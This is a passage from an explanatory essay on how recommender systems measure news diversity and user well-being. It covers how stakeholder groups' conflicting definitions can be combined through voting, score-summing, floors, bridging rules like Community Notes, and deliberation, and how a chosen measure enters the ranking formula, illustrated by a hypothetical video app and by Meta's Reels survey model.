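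The formula also treats all categories as equally different, so it counts two left-wing parties as being as far apart as the extreme left and the extreme right. When the target comes from the available articles, a biased newsroom can get a perfect score by reproducing its own bias. An outside target, such as the parties' shares of seats in parliament, would reveal the bias, though it would leave out movements without seats.

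Software also has to find the viewpoints and the minorities. In *RADio*, a longer article on the framework, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) tested it on six weeks of MSN News data from 2019. They used the strength of an article's sentiment as a stand-in for Activation. For Alternative Voices, they counted a person named in an article as a minority voice if the software could not link that person to a Wikipedia page. They rightly call this "largely oversimplified", since it would include a white male accountant with no Wikipedia page and leave out a famous activist from a minority.

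The results still show a limit of the older measure, intra-list distance. Four modern recommenders all scored 0.98 or 0.99 on it, because almost any two news articles use mostly different words. The metrics based on simpler data were more informative. On topic calibration, for instance, the four scored 0.57 to 0.58, while a list of the most popular articles scored 0.65. A random selection diverged most on every metric, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues reject the naive conclusion that it would be the best choice for a critical newsroom. They advise developers to aim for the targets deliberately.

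### In the newsroom

Ekstra Bladet has good reason to measure what its recommenders select. Vrijenhoek recounts that personalisation raised its click-through rate by 80%, but that during the 2022 Danish election, readers with personalised pages read more soft news than readers who saw the editors' selection. In 2024 the paper hosted a competition to predict its readers' clicks. The top entries were about equally accurate but recommended very different mixes of articles, with the news category making up 42% of recommendations in one entry and only 4% in another.

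Vrijenhoek ran four two-hour workshops with the newspaper's editorial, technical, business and strategy staff, with seven to ten people at each. Several had never talked to colleagues from the other department before. The participants wanted each block of recommendations to reflect the newspaper's whole range, niche stories to reach interested readers, some articles to surprise people, and hard news to stay near the top. They didn't adopt any one of the four models, and when equal coverage of political parties came up, one participant said that this wasn't the newspaper's job.

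The divergence formula suited some of these aims. "Range" became a low divergence between the topics recommended and the topics published, and "surprise" became a high divergence between the recommendations and the reader's history. A simple percentage was enough for hard news. Vrijenhoek's team then computed the metrics for four existing algorithms on the newspaper's public dataset. The staff mostly read the graphs correctly but didn't trust their own readings, and one asked what they could do if an algorithm was underperforming.

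Seeing the results also changed the staff's minds about newsworthiness. They had defined it as the share of hard news, but now decided that it depended on the day. Drones, for example, had been a niche subject until people spotted Russian ones over Copenhagen. A list of currently important topics would solve this, but the participants were sure that nobody at Ekstra Bladet would maintain one.

Ideas of diversity also vary within public media. Vrijenhoek also interviewed staff at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, and asked them to put together a diverse set of recommendations while thinking aloud. They considered 35 different dimensions of diversity, and no two people used the same set. As at the BBC, colleagues with a common mission disagreed about what it required. This supports the case for local definitions, but it shows that an organisation that has chosen a democratic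 model must still work out what diversity means in practice. The evidence from newsrooms so far consists of workshops, interviews and prototypes, and none of it shows that the five metrics have changed what a news site's readers see every day.

### Whether readers notice or care

In offline tests, increasing diversity involves a fairly small trade-off. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) reordered news articles, including some from Ekstra Bladet, by how they framed an issue, for example as a matter of economics or of morality. This improved the normative metrics but slightly reduced personalisation. Such tests use past clicks, however, and *D-RDW* notes that researchers still need to study whether people perceive the added diversity.

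The experiments with real readers are mostly older. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, built a news app and found that diverse recommendations were about as useful to readers as recommendations based on their preferences. Readers of the diverse version, especially conservatives, were also more tolerant of opposing views. During a state election in Lower Saxony, Lischka, Heitz and colleagues (2023) varied how visible the parties were in a news app. People who saw more news about small parties read more and knew more, but their votes were unlikely to change.

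The closest test of the metrics themselves was less encouraging. In *It ain't easy*, Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024) showed 715 people in the Netherlands articles about a proposed transgender law. They varied the amount of activating language (low or high) and of alternative voices (low, medium or high), then measured support for the policy, tolerance and political participation. The effects were very small at best. One session is a weak test, since a single visit to a news site would not be expected to change these much. But if the purpose of diversity is to make people more tolerant or politically active, a good score on Activation or Alternative Voices doesn't yet show that a recommender serves that purpose.

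A live test can measure what people read as well as what they see. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes one in which an established news outlet randomly assigned paying readers to personalised or ordinary recommendations. The test covered both the articles displayed and the articles readers chose, with topic variety used as a sign of how well informed readers were. This is still an inference, because people can open articles on many topics without remembering them.

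### From diversity to well-being

Vrijenhoek reduces the design of a diversity metric to four decisions: what to measure, what to compare it with, whether the two should be close or far apart, and whether position in the list matters. These decisions make sense only after someone has stated what the recommender is for. The same order applies to well-being. The operator of the video app could first write down that on school nights the app should help teenagers stop watching when they had planned to. It might then count how often they stay past that time, instead of starting with watch time and looking for a favourable interpretation. Writing the purpose down also lets a parent dispute it separately from the measurement. Vrijenhoek warns that a company can easily adjust a flexible metric in its own favour, but argues that outsiders can at least examine the metric's definition without access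 to the code.

The diversity formula works poorly for well-being. Diversity is partly a property of the list, so a deliberative democrat can say that list B gives both sides a fair hearing even if the viewer skips the first video. But the same list can be good for one viewer and bad for another, because well-being is a property of the person. The formula also needs a target distribution, and nobody knows what share of comedy belongs in a good life. The operator can count late-night videos or guitar lessons as a quick check on its ranking, but to measure well-being it would still have to ask the seventeen-year-old the next day.

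## Choosing between conflicting definitions

Suppose the operator of the video app has a definition of well-being from each of its four groups and must choose one ranking policy. Policy A ranks by engagement. Policy B also gives weight to predicted survey answers. Policy C limits what users under 18 can watch at night. After a trial of each policy, every group rates all three from 0 to 10 by its own definition. Teenagers rate C lowest because the limits reduce their enjoyment more than their regret. The figures are invented.

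| Group | A: engagement | B: survey-weighted | C: night limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Parents | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Creators | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Operator | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Each policy is some group's favourite, and any switch from one to another makes at least one group worse off. The operator therefore can't reject a policy on the grounds that another is better for everyone. It needs a rule for combining the scores, and depending on which of four reasonable rules it uses, it could end up choosing any of the three policies.

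| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | **26** | 25 | 22 |
| Highest sum, with parents counted twice | 27 | 28 | **31** |
| Most points in a Borda vote | 4 | **6** | 2 |
| Highest score for the worst-off group | 1 | 3 | **4** |

Stakeholder groups should agree on a rule for choosing between definitions before anyone sees the scores, because someone who has seen them can get the policy they want by arguing for the rule that favors it. Stray and colleagues (2022) list resolving trade-offs between stakeholders among the field's open problems.

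### One party decides

At present, the operator of a recommender system usually decides which definition to use. The operator's designers choose what to build and which kinds of feedback to collect, as Ekstrand and colleagues describe, and everyone else can only react to those choices.

Letting one party decide is quick, and outsiders know who is to blame. The operator is a reasonable choice because it has the most data and goes out of business if the app fails. In the example, it would choose B, which happens to be the teenagers' favourite too. But if the operator had rated A one point higher than B, it would have chosen A, which parents rate at 1.

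Someone else could also choose the definition. Parents, for example, have a strong claim to decide when their thirteen-year-old goes to bed, but a much weaker claim to decide how an app ranks videos for adults.

### Adding up the scores

The operator could weight each group's score and add them up, much as X's ranking formula does with predicted actions. Unlike a vote, a sum accounts for how much each group gains or loses. It also lets a large gain for one group offset a large loss for another. With equal weights, A wins because the creators' 10 makes up for the parents' 1.

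The weights can matter more than the scores. Suppose parents have weight w and the other groups weight 1. The totals are 25 + w for A, 22 + 3w for B and 13 + 9w for C. All three policies tie at 26.5 when w = 1.5, with A winning at lower values of w and C at higher ones. B never wins outright, although three of the four groups prefer it to A and three prefer it to C.

Any particular weight is hard to justify. Weighting groups by their size would leave creators with almost no influence, and it's unclear how many people a company counts as. Burke and colleagues suggest that experts could instead compare pairs of results and say which is better overall, so a model can learn the trade-offs from their answers. People may find this easier than naming weights, but somebody still has to choose the experts.

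### Whether one group's points equal another's

Adding up the scores also requires a point to mean the same thing for every group. If parents rated the policies out of 20 instead of 10, their scores would double, which would have the same effect as counting them twice, so choosing a scale also sets the weights. The problem gets worse when the scores come from different kinds of measurement, such as lost viewers and hours of sleep, because there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

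To use the worst-off rule, the operator has to know that one group's 4 is worse than another's 5, whereas a sum requires knowing that the groups' points are equally large. Suppose creators rate generously, so all their scores are two points too high. Correcting them to 8, 3 and 2 takes two points from every policy, so the order of the sums doesn't change. But the lowest scores become 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so the worst-off rule now picks B.

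A common fix is to rescale each group's scores so that its least favourite policy gets 0 and its favourite gets 1. The totals are then about 2.47 for A, 2.42 for B and 1 for C, so A wins narrowly. But if the operator drops C and rescales again, B beats A by 3 to 1. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether C, which had no chance of winning, is on the list.

Groups can also exaggerate their ratings. Parents, who strongly dislike A, could raise their score for B from 3 to 5 and give B the higher total, 27 to 26. Measured indicators are harder to manipulate than ratings, but someone has to convert them into points.

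### Voting, and what Arrow's theorem rules out

A vote avoids these comparisons by using only each group's ranking of the policies. In a Borda vote on three options, a voter's favourite gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none. Teenagers and the operator each give B two points, while parents and creators each give it one, so B wins with 6. The method favours options that most voters find acceptable, but it doesn't account for how strongly they feel. Parents prefer C to B by six points and teenagers prefer B to A by one, but each preference counts as one step in the ranking.

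Whoever writes the ballot can also manipulate Borda. Suppose someone who wants A adds three slightly worse versions of it. Creators rank all three between A and B, and the other groups rank them just below A. With six options, first place is worth five points, and A now beats B 16 to 15, even though no group has changed its mind about A or B.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule of this kind has some such flaw. His theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

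- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Borda violates the condition about pairs, as the padded ballot shows. Deciding each pair by majority vote meets all three conditions, but it doesn't always produce a ranking, because X can beat Y, Y can beat Z, and Z can beat X.

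The theorem requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, so a fair choice may still be possible for the rankings the groups actually have. The app's policies run from the loosest (A) to the strictest (C), and every group likes a policy less the further it is from the group's favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority votes don't form a cycle when preferences have this shape. Here B beats both A and C by three groups to one, which is a good argument for B.

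The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. Sums and the worst-off rule use scores, so they can avoid the impossibility, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this requires scores to be at least somewhat comparable between groups. The theorem does not address who should get a vote.

### Protecting the worst-off and setting floors

The worst-off rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. It prevents the majority from sacrificing one group for everyone else's benefit. But it can require large losses for other groups in return for a small gain in the lowest score. Moving from B to C raises the lowest score from 3 to 4, while teenagers lose three points and the operator loses five. The creators and the operator score lowest under C, and many people would doubt that a company with a disappointing quarter is badly off in Rawls's sense.

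There is a family of rules between the sum and the worst-off rule, called power means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the groups' scores. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p goes to minus infinity only the lowest score matters. At p = ½ the three policies get 5.8, 6.0 and 5.3, so B wins. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) studies how to work out which member of this family fits a decision-maker's past choices.

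Floors are simpler. The operator rules out any policy that leaves a group below some minimum, then picks the best of the rest. A floor of 3 rules out A, and B has the higher sum of the remaining two. A floor of 4 leaves only C, and a floor of 5 rules out all three. Floors suit serious harms, which people may find easier to recognise than to weigh. They also don't require comparisons between groups, because each group can set its minimum on its own scale. But a policy just above the floor counts as no worse than one far above it, unless the second step accounts for the difference.

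Where a floor is set also depends on whose interests it serves. Burke and colleagues describe a simulated shop that recommends its most profitable items from among those with a predicted rating above some floor. Profit peaks with a floor of 4.5, because 4.9 leaves too few items to find profitable ones, and at 3.0 customers reject the poor suggestions. This floor protects customers only as far as doing so makes money, and customers who set it themselves might choose a higher one.

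### WeBuildAI: models that vote for people

The best-documented attempt to let stakeholders vote on an algorithm comes from food donation. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with the non-profit's stakeholders on an algorithm to rank the possible recipients of each donation. The main conflict was between sending food where people needed it most and keeping the drives short.

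Since nobody could vote on every donation, each participant built a model to vote in their place. There were 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two hypothetical organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since their last donation and other factors. From the answers, the researchers estimated

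Uᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x

where x lists an organisation's factors and βᵢ contains the importance that person i gives to each of them. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Fifteen people completed all the sessions and chose between their two models, and ten of them preferred the one learned from their answers.

An earlier paper on the approach, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), reported that such models were roughly 90% accurate. Lee and colleagues tested 14 of the learned models on 50 new questions. The models matched their owners' answers 83% of the time on average, but individual accuracy ranged from 56%, little better than a coin toss, to 94%.

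For each donation, the models rank every eligible organisation, and a Borda vote combines the rankings. All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Even the donors ranked themselves last or joint last. After the vote, a human dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final decision.

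The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the staff's. The Gini index of inequality, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, fell from 68 to 42. The algorithm sent donations to poorer areas, yet the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Both goals could improve because staff had chosen recipients more from memory and convenience than by deliberately trading one goal off against the other. An operator that already optimises its recommender heavily should expect a smaller improvement in both goals at once. The comparison was a simulation, so it can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

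Participants considered the process fair, but they had volunteered for it and spent hours on it. The people who eat the food took no part; staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. One volunteer found that the non-profit's staff gave less weight to poverty and access to food than she did. She still trusted the algorithm but trusted the non-profit less.

The way the researchers asked also changed the answers. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote a rule but favoured short trips when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. Teenagers on the video app might likewise give answers that differ from their written principles if they compared pairs of feeds.

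*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using the same kind of vote to govern AI systems built from many contributors' models. The researchers haven't tried this, since they assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

### SCRUF-D: a vote for every list

WeBuildAI's participants set a policy in advance, whereas SCRUF-D, a design for recommenders, holds a small vote each time a user arrives. In *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) represent each fairness concern with a software agent. Each agent measures how fairly the system has recently treated its concern and how well that concern suits the current user, and it ranks the items.

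The system first decides which agents take part. One option, called Least Fair, always picks the agent whose concern has fared worst. Another is a lottery in which an agent's chance is proportional to

(1 − fairness) × compatibility²

Suppose the video app has two agents. The one for new musicians has a fairness of 0.6 and a compatibility of 0.5 with this user, and the one for foreign-language videos has a fairness of 0.8 and a compatibility of 1. The products are 0.1 and 0.2, so the foreign-language agent has a two-in-three chance of being chosen. New musicians have fared worse, but this user is less likely to want their videos, and their agent will be chosen for another user.

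The system then combines the chosen agent's ranking with that of the ordinary recommender. Aird and colleagues compared three ways of doing this: Borda, Copeland (which counts wins in pairwise contests) and "rescoring" (which adds a fixed bonus to the items the agent is meant to promote). They tested these on past film ratings and microloans, with three agents for each. The film agents' goals were to place work by women writers or directors near the top of lists, to have non-English films do as well as English ones, and to make films from before 1990 a quarter of all recommendations.

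On the loan data, Least Fair scored high on fairness but lost accuracy because it ignored users' tastes. Borda preserved accuracy somewhat better than the other methods but improved fairness least. Rescoring did best, with a fairness of more than 0.9 out of 1 and no noticeable loss of accuracy. The researchers summarised fairness across the agents using a power mean with p = ½, so neglecting one agent lowered the result.

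Rescoring uses scores, so it brings back the problem of choosing weights. Its bonus of 0.5 came from earlier experiments, not from any stakeholder. The researchers also chose the fairness targets themselves and say they haven't yet done the full consultation needed to set them. Applying the design elsewhere also takes work. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left SCRUF-D out of its comparisons because the agents and their voting would have needed separate design and calibration for each of four datasets.

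### Bridging and Community Notes

Bridging means favouring items approved by people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (2023) calls this "diverse approval" and also counts other approaches as bridging, such as showing people sources they don't normally see. The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note publicly only if its ratings meet a bridging rule.

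Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the method when both the feature and the company had other names. It needs no information about anyone's politics. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not, as

r̂(u, n) = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this user is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a line, so their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint and leniency. An ordinary recommender would use the product to show people notes from their own side, but Community Notes uses iₙ instead.

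For example, suppose 80 raters are at f = 1 and 20 are at f = −1, and μ is 0.3. Note X seems helpful to 95% of the large camp and 15% of the small one. Note Y seems helpful to 75% of each. On a simple count X wins, by 79% to 75%. Leaving out leniency, the model has to solve two equations for X:

0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.95

0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.15

The solution is iₙ = 0.25 and fₙ = 0.40 for the first note, and iₙ = 0.45 and fₙ = 0 for note Y. The platform X displays a note if its iₙ is at least 0.40, so only note Y appears. In this simple case, iₙ depends on the midpoint between the two camps' approval rates and not on the size of each camp.

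Fitting the model to real data also requires a penalty on large parameters, so that a few ratings don't sway the estimates too much. This penalty is five times as large for μ, iᵤ and iₙ (0.15) as for the factors (0.03). The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever possible, and a note gets a high iₙ only if people with different viewpoints like it. The 2022 version then dropped raters who had too often disagreed with the provisional results and ran the model again. Twitter's earlier rule simply required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, people, especially Republicans, considered the notes chosen by bridging more helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same formula and the 0.40 threshold to reproduce the system's core, although X has added other models and checks.

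### Whose agreement counts

Bridging stops a large camp from outvoting a small one, but it also gives the large camp a veto. If a note warns that a video's flashing lights could trigger seizures, people with epilepsy may find it essential, but it won't appear if most raters find it pointless. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fully solve this, because it would also let in partisan notes. Such concerns need a guaranteed minimum of protection, or a right, that doesn't depend on other people's approval.

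The result also depends on which divide the system is designed to bridge. A crude version for the video app would average the scores within each of two camps and then take the midpoint of the two averages. If the camps are parents and everyone else, the midpoints for A, B and C are 4.7, 5.2 and 6.7, so C wins. If the camps are creators and everyone else, the midpoints are 7.7, 5.8 and 5.0, so A wins.

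Community Notes places all raters on a single line. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second line and found that it explained little, but they had only about 124,000 ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line that improved predictions. The first line runs from left to right politically, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left and right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

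X may have been right to suppress the remaining notes, since their iₙ is also low in the two-line model and some may be less helpful. But the one-line model scores them as mildly unpopular, which hides the support they have from one side of a real divide. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether such notes should appear.

Rules about who may take part can also suppress minority views. In September 2022 Community Notes began scoring raters by how often they agreed with a note's final status, and new contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that the remaining minority raters moved closer to the centre. Controversial topics also received relatively fewer notes. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, which may have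 changed who took part and how. However, people who had been rating before the change shifted more than newcomers did, which is consistent with them adapting to the new rule.

The problem here is rewarding agreement, not the bridging formula itself. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent after accounting for their viewpoint, so that someone who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep their influence. In their tests, this weighting also predicted ratings better.

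Even an ideal formula can only find agreement among the people who take part. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that 20% of raters produce 80% of the ratings. A video app that relied on volunteers in this way would probably get a lot of input from keen creators and little from the parents of its users.

### Deliberation by a sample of those affected

All these rules choose from a list of options that somebody else wrote. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that collecting and combining individual preferences is therefore not enough for democratic control of an algorithm, and cites WeBuildAI as an example of the approach it criticises. One alternative is to draw a random sample of the people affected, give them evidence and time to question each other, and let them propose new options.

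On the video app, such a panel might learn that parents mainly object to autoplay at night, and that creators could accept a limit on it if new videos got more exposure in the afternoon. Suppose this policy, D, scores 6 with teenagers and 7 with each of the other groups. Its sum of 27 and lowest score of 6 are both higher than those of A, B and C. A Borda vote would still pick B, with 8 points to D's 6, because D is no group's first choice, but a panel that had discussed the options might well prefer D.

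*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) combines deliberation with a voting rule to divide a budget between projects. Participants reviewed 30 proposals at home and then decided together how the algorithm should balance individual votes against shared values. Each person later got a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent their share of a virtual budget. The underlying method gives every voter an equal share, so a minority can pool its money to fund a project it wants. An operator could divide the slots in a feed this way, though not a single decision about night limits.

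Deliberation is slow and expensive, and confident speakers can dominate it, especially when thirteen-year-olds sit with adults. Like the BBC's editors, a panel can't judge every feed, so it is better suited to setting floors and weights once or twice a year for software to apply. The operator should commit beforehand to adopting the panel's decision or explaining publicly why it won't, since otherwise it still decides alone.

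## Putting the chosen measure into the ranking

A panel's decision affects people's feeds only once engineers build it into the software. Suppose the operator of the video app starts with the teenagers' definition and asks a sample of them whether individual videos were worth their time. Their answers will cover a tiny share of what people watch, whereas the ranking formula has an engagement prediction for every video. The operator has to decide where in the system to use the new measure and how much weight to give it.

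### Training, launch and serving

In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues list three stages at which a measure can be used. In training, it can be one of the objectives a model learns to meet. At launch, it can help decide which changes to the recommender go live. At serving, the system can use it to add, remove or reorder items just before the user sees them.

A launch rule needs the least data, because the operator only has to survey enough people to compare those who got a change with those who didn't. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, for example, asks users about qualities such as "inspiration" and "relevance" and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary on feed design. But a launch rule can only choose among changes that somebody has proposed. If every team at the video app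 is trying to raise watch time, the rule will block some bad ideas, but nobody will be working on getting guitar lessons to the people who want them.

Companies also use launch rules to protect earlier gains. Stray and colleagues (2022) describe "guardrails", which limit how much a later change may lower a measure. Capping the total drop also helps. If the limit is 0.5% per launch, ten launches in a year could lower the measure by almost 5% without breaking the rule.

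A rule applied when videos are served needs a prediction for every candidate video, but engineers can adjust or remove it quickly. The measure can also be used in training. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trains the ranking function on both plentiful behaviour, such as likes and skips, and sparse questionnaire answers. Such a model can learn patterns that no hand-written formula contains, but it is harder to tell how much the questionnaire answers affected any particular ranking.

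The table compares the main techniques as the video app might use them. The delays are rough.

| Technique | Use on the video app | Data | Delay before the operator can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added term in the score | Predicted worth counts towards each video's score | Thousands of survey answers | A week or two of testing, once a prediction model exists |
| Constraint | Videos below some predicted worth can't appear | The same answers, and an agreed floor | The same |
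| Re-ranking | A rule breaks up long runs of comedy | Properties of the whole list, such as topics | None for the list itself, days or weeks for users' reactions |
| Classifier trained on human labels | A model detects good lessons | A written definition and many labelled examples | Months |
| Language model as scorer | A chatbot-type model scores each video against a written definition | The definition, and some human labels to check the scores | Days |
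| Optimisation for long-term outcomes | The feed favours videos that lead to better weeks | Records linking what people saw to how they were later | Weeks or months for every round of learning |

### Adding a term to the score

A weighted average is the common way to balance several objectives, as Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, a paper from the social media company ShareChat, explain. With two objectives the formula is

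score = (1 − λ) × engagement + λ × value

Here "value" means only the predicted chance that the viewer would call the video worth their time, and λ is its weight, from 0 to 1. Suppose the app has three candidates for the seventeen-year-old: a comedy clip (X), a guitar tutorial (Y) and an explanation of tomorrow's chemistry homework (Z). The figures are invented.

| Video | Engagement | Predicted "worth my time" | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
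|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (comedy) | 0.60 | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Y (guitar) | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 | **0.525** | **0.575** |
| Z (chemistry) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As λ rises, X's score falls by 0.30 per unit and Y's rises by 0.25, so the scores are equal when 0.60 − 0.30λ = 0.45 + 0.25λ, or λ ≈ 0.27. Below that value, the comedy clip still ranks first. An operator could therefore set λ = 0.2 and truthfully announce that its ranking "includes well-being", even though this girl would still see the same video first.

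A parents' measure might rate the three videos 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If it replaces the teenagers' measure and λ stays at 0.3, the scores become 0.48 for X, 0.435 for Y and 0.62 for Z. The chemistry video moves to the top and the guitar tutorial drops to the bottom, although only the measure has changed. People therefore gain little by arguing about how much well-being should count before they agree on whose measure to use.

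Combining the two measures doesn't easily resolve the disagreement. If the operator averages them equally, Z still ranks first, and Y ranks first only when the teenagers' measure gets more than about 88% of the weight. The parents' ratings range from 0.2 to 0.9 and the teenagers' only from 0.3 to 0.7, so the parents' opinions affect the combined scores more. This is the same problem of comparing one group's points with another's, but it is harder to notice inside a ranking formula.

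Uncertain predictions have a similar effect. A model with little data about a viewer makes predictions close to the average. If it predicted 0.46 for X, 0.54 for Y and 0.50 for Z, the order of the three would be right, but λ would have to pass 0.65 before the guitar tutorial ranked first. A weight of 0.3 doesn't mean that the measure has 30% of the influence, so the operator has to look at how the feeds change.

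### Floors and finished lists

The operator could instead use a constraint, ranking by engagement alone but excluding any video with a predicted worth below 0.4. That removes the comedy clip, and the chemistry video comes first because its engagement is higher than the guitar tutorial's. No choice of λ produces this result with the teenagers' measure. The chemistry video is a reasonable compromise that neither of the other videos beats on both engagement and worth, but a weighted sum always ranks one of them higher. This is because a feed that alternated between the other two would match the chemistry video's worth of 0.50 on average and have a higher average engagement, 0.525.

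Whether that alternating feed is as good as a feed full of videos like Z depends on what the measure is for. If the aim is a decent average over the evening, the alternating feed is slightly better. If the aim is to spare teenagers videos they will think a waste of time, half of it fails. A weight suits goals where a gain on one video can make up for a loss on another. Otherwise, a floor is more suitable.

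Neither method accounts for repetition, although the twentieth comedy clip in a row may be worth less than the first, so re-ranking has to correct for this. Social Media Today reported that Pinterest has a final layer for this purpose. Earlier stages mostly optimise for actions such as saving an image, while the last one optimises the composition of the whole feed.

There are about 5 × 10²⁴ ways to choose and order ten videos from 300, so no system can score every possible list. A common shortcut is to fill the list one place at a time, each time picking the video that adds most to those already chosen. Simple rules, such as a limit on consecutive comedy clips, take even less computation. But a re-ranker can work only with the videos that reach it, so if candidate generation has dropped every guitar lesson because the girl rarely clicks on them, the re-ranker can't add any to her list.

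### Predicting the answers people didn't give

To use a survey when ranking videos, the operator has to predict how each viewer would answer about each video. YouTube was early to do this at scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues documented in 2019 how YouTube trained a neural network to predict survey responses and used the predictions in ranking, alongside predictions of engagement. In 2021, YouTube's Cristos Goodrow said that the company predicts potential responses "for everyone". Even a viewer who has never seen a YouTube survey gets recommendations that depend partly on the answers of people who behave similarly.

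People who answer surveys may not be typical. Suppose 100 people watch a video and half are satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied viewers answer the survey but only 2% of the dissatisfied ones do, the operator gets five positive answers and one negative, and the video appears to satisfy 83% of viewers. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a Google paper, addresses this problem in a large system that uses predictions of both satisfaction and engagement in its ranking.

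Platforms can also train a model on survey answers to find what people don't want. *USM* (2024) describes one that a platform launched to limit bad experiences. Reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers rating content inappropriate by 2.06%. These gains are modest, but the fall in all three is useful evidence, because the model could have learned to improve the survey answers without improving people's experience.

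### Meta's survey model for Reels

In January 2026 Meta described how it uses a survey to help rank Reels, the short videos on Facebook. Each day it asks viewers in some randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Its engineers grouped the answers into two classes to reduce noise and trained a small model to predict the class. This model takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, so it only has to learn how those predictions relate to the survey answers.

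Meta uses the result at two stages. The final ranking formula includes the predicted probability of a match, so likely matches get a modest boost and unlikely ones move down. At the earlier stage that gathers candidates, the result helps identify each person's interests and find more videos that fit them, which can bring in videos that a change to the final ranking alone would never reach.

Meta compared the model with the rules of thumb it had used before to infer interests.

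| Offline test | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of videos classified correctly) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that the method found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches. A rule that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The new model is clearly better, though more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not real matches.

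In a randomized A/B test on more than ten million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports that retention improved, without giving a figure, and that users were shown more niche videos in place of generic popular ones. Its post doesn't give the test's length or margins of error.

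These results are good evidence that asking people about their interests works better than guessing them from clicks. They are weaker evidence of what Meta would give up for its users, because engagement rose too, so a company that cared only about engagement would have launched the same model.

Asking whether a video "matches your interests" measures taste and leaves out most of what the groups around the video app meant by well-being. It might help the seventeen-year-old, who could truthfully say that guitar lessons match her interests a great deal even though she seldom clicks on them. But the comedy matches her interests too, even on the fortieth clip. Her answer wouldn't show whether she meant to spend an hour on it, should be asleep, or will be glad tomorrow that she watched. For someone with an eating disorder, diet videos may match an interest perfectly. Parents have no say in the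 answer, and creators benefit only if their videos suit someone's taste.

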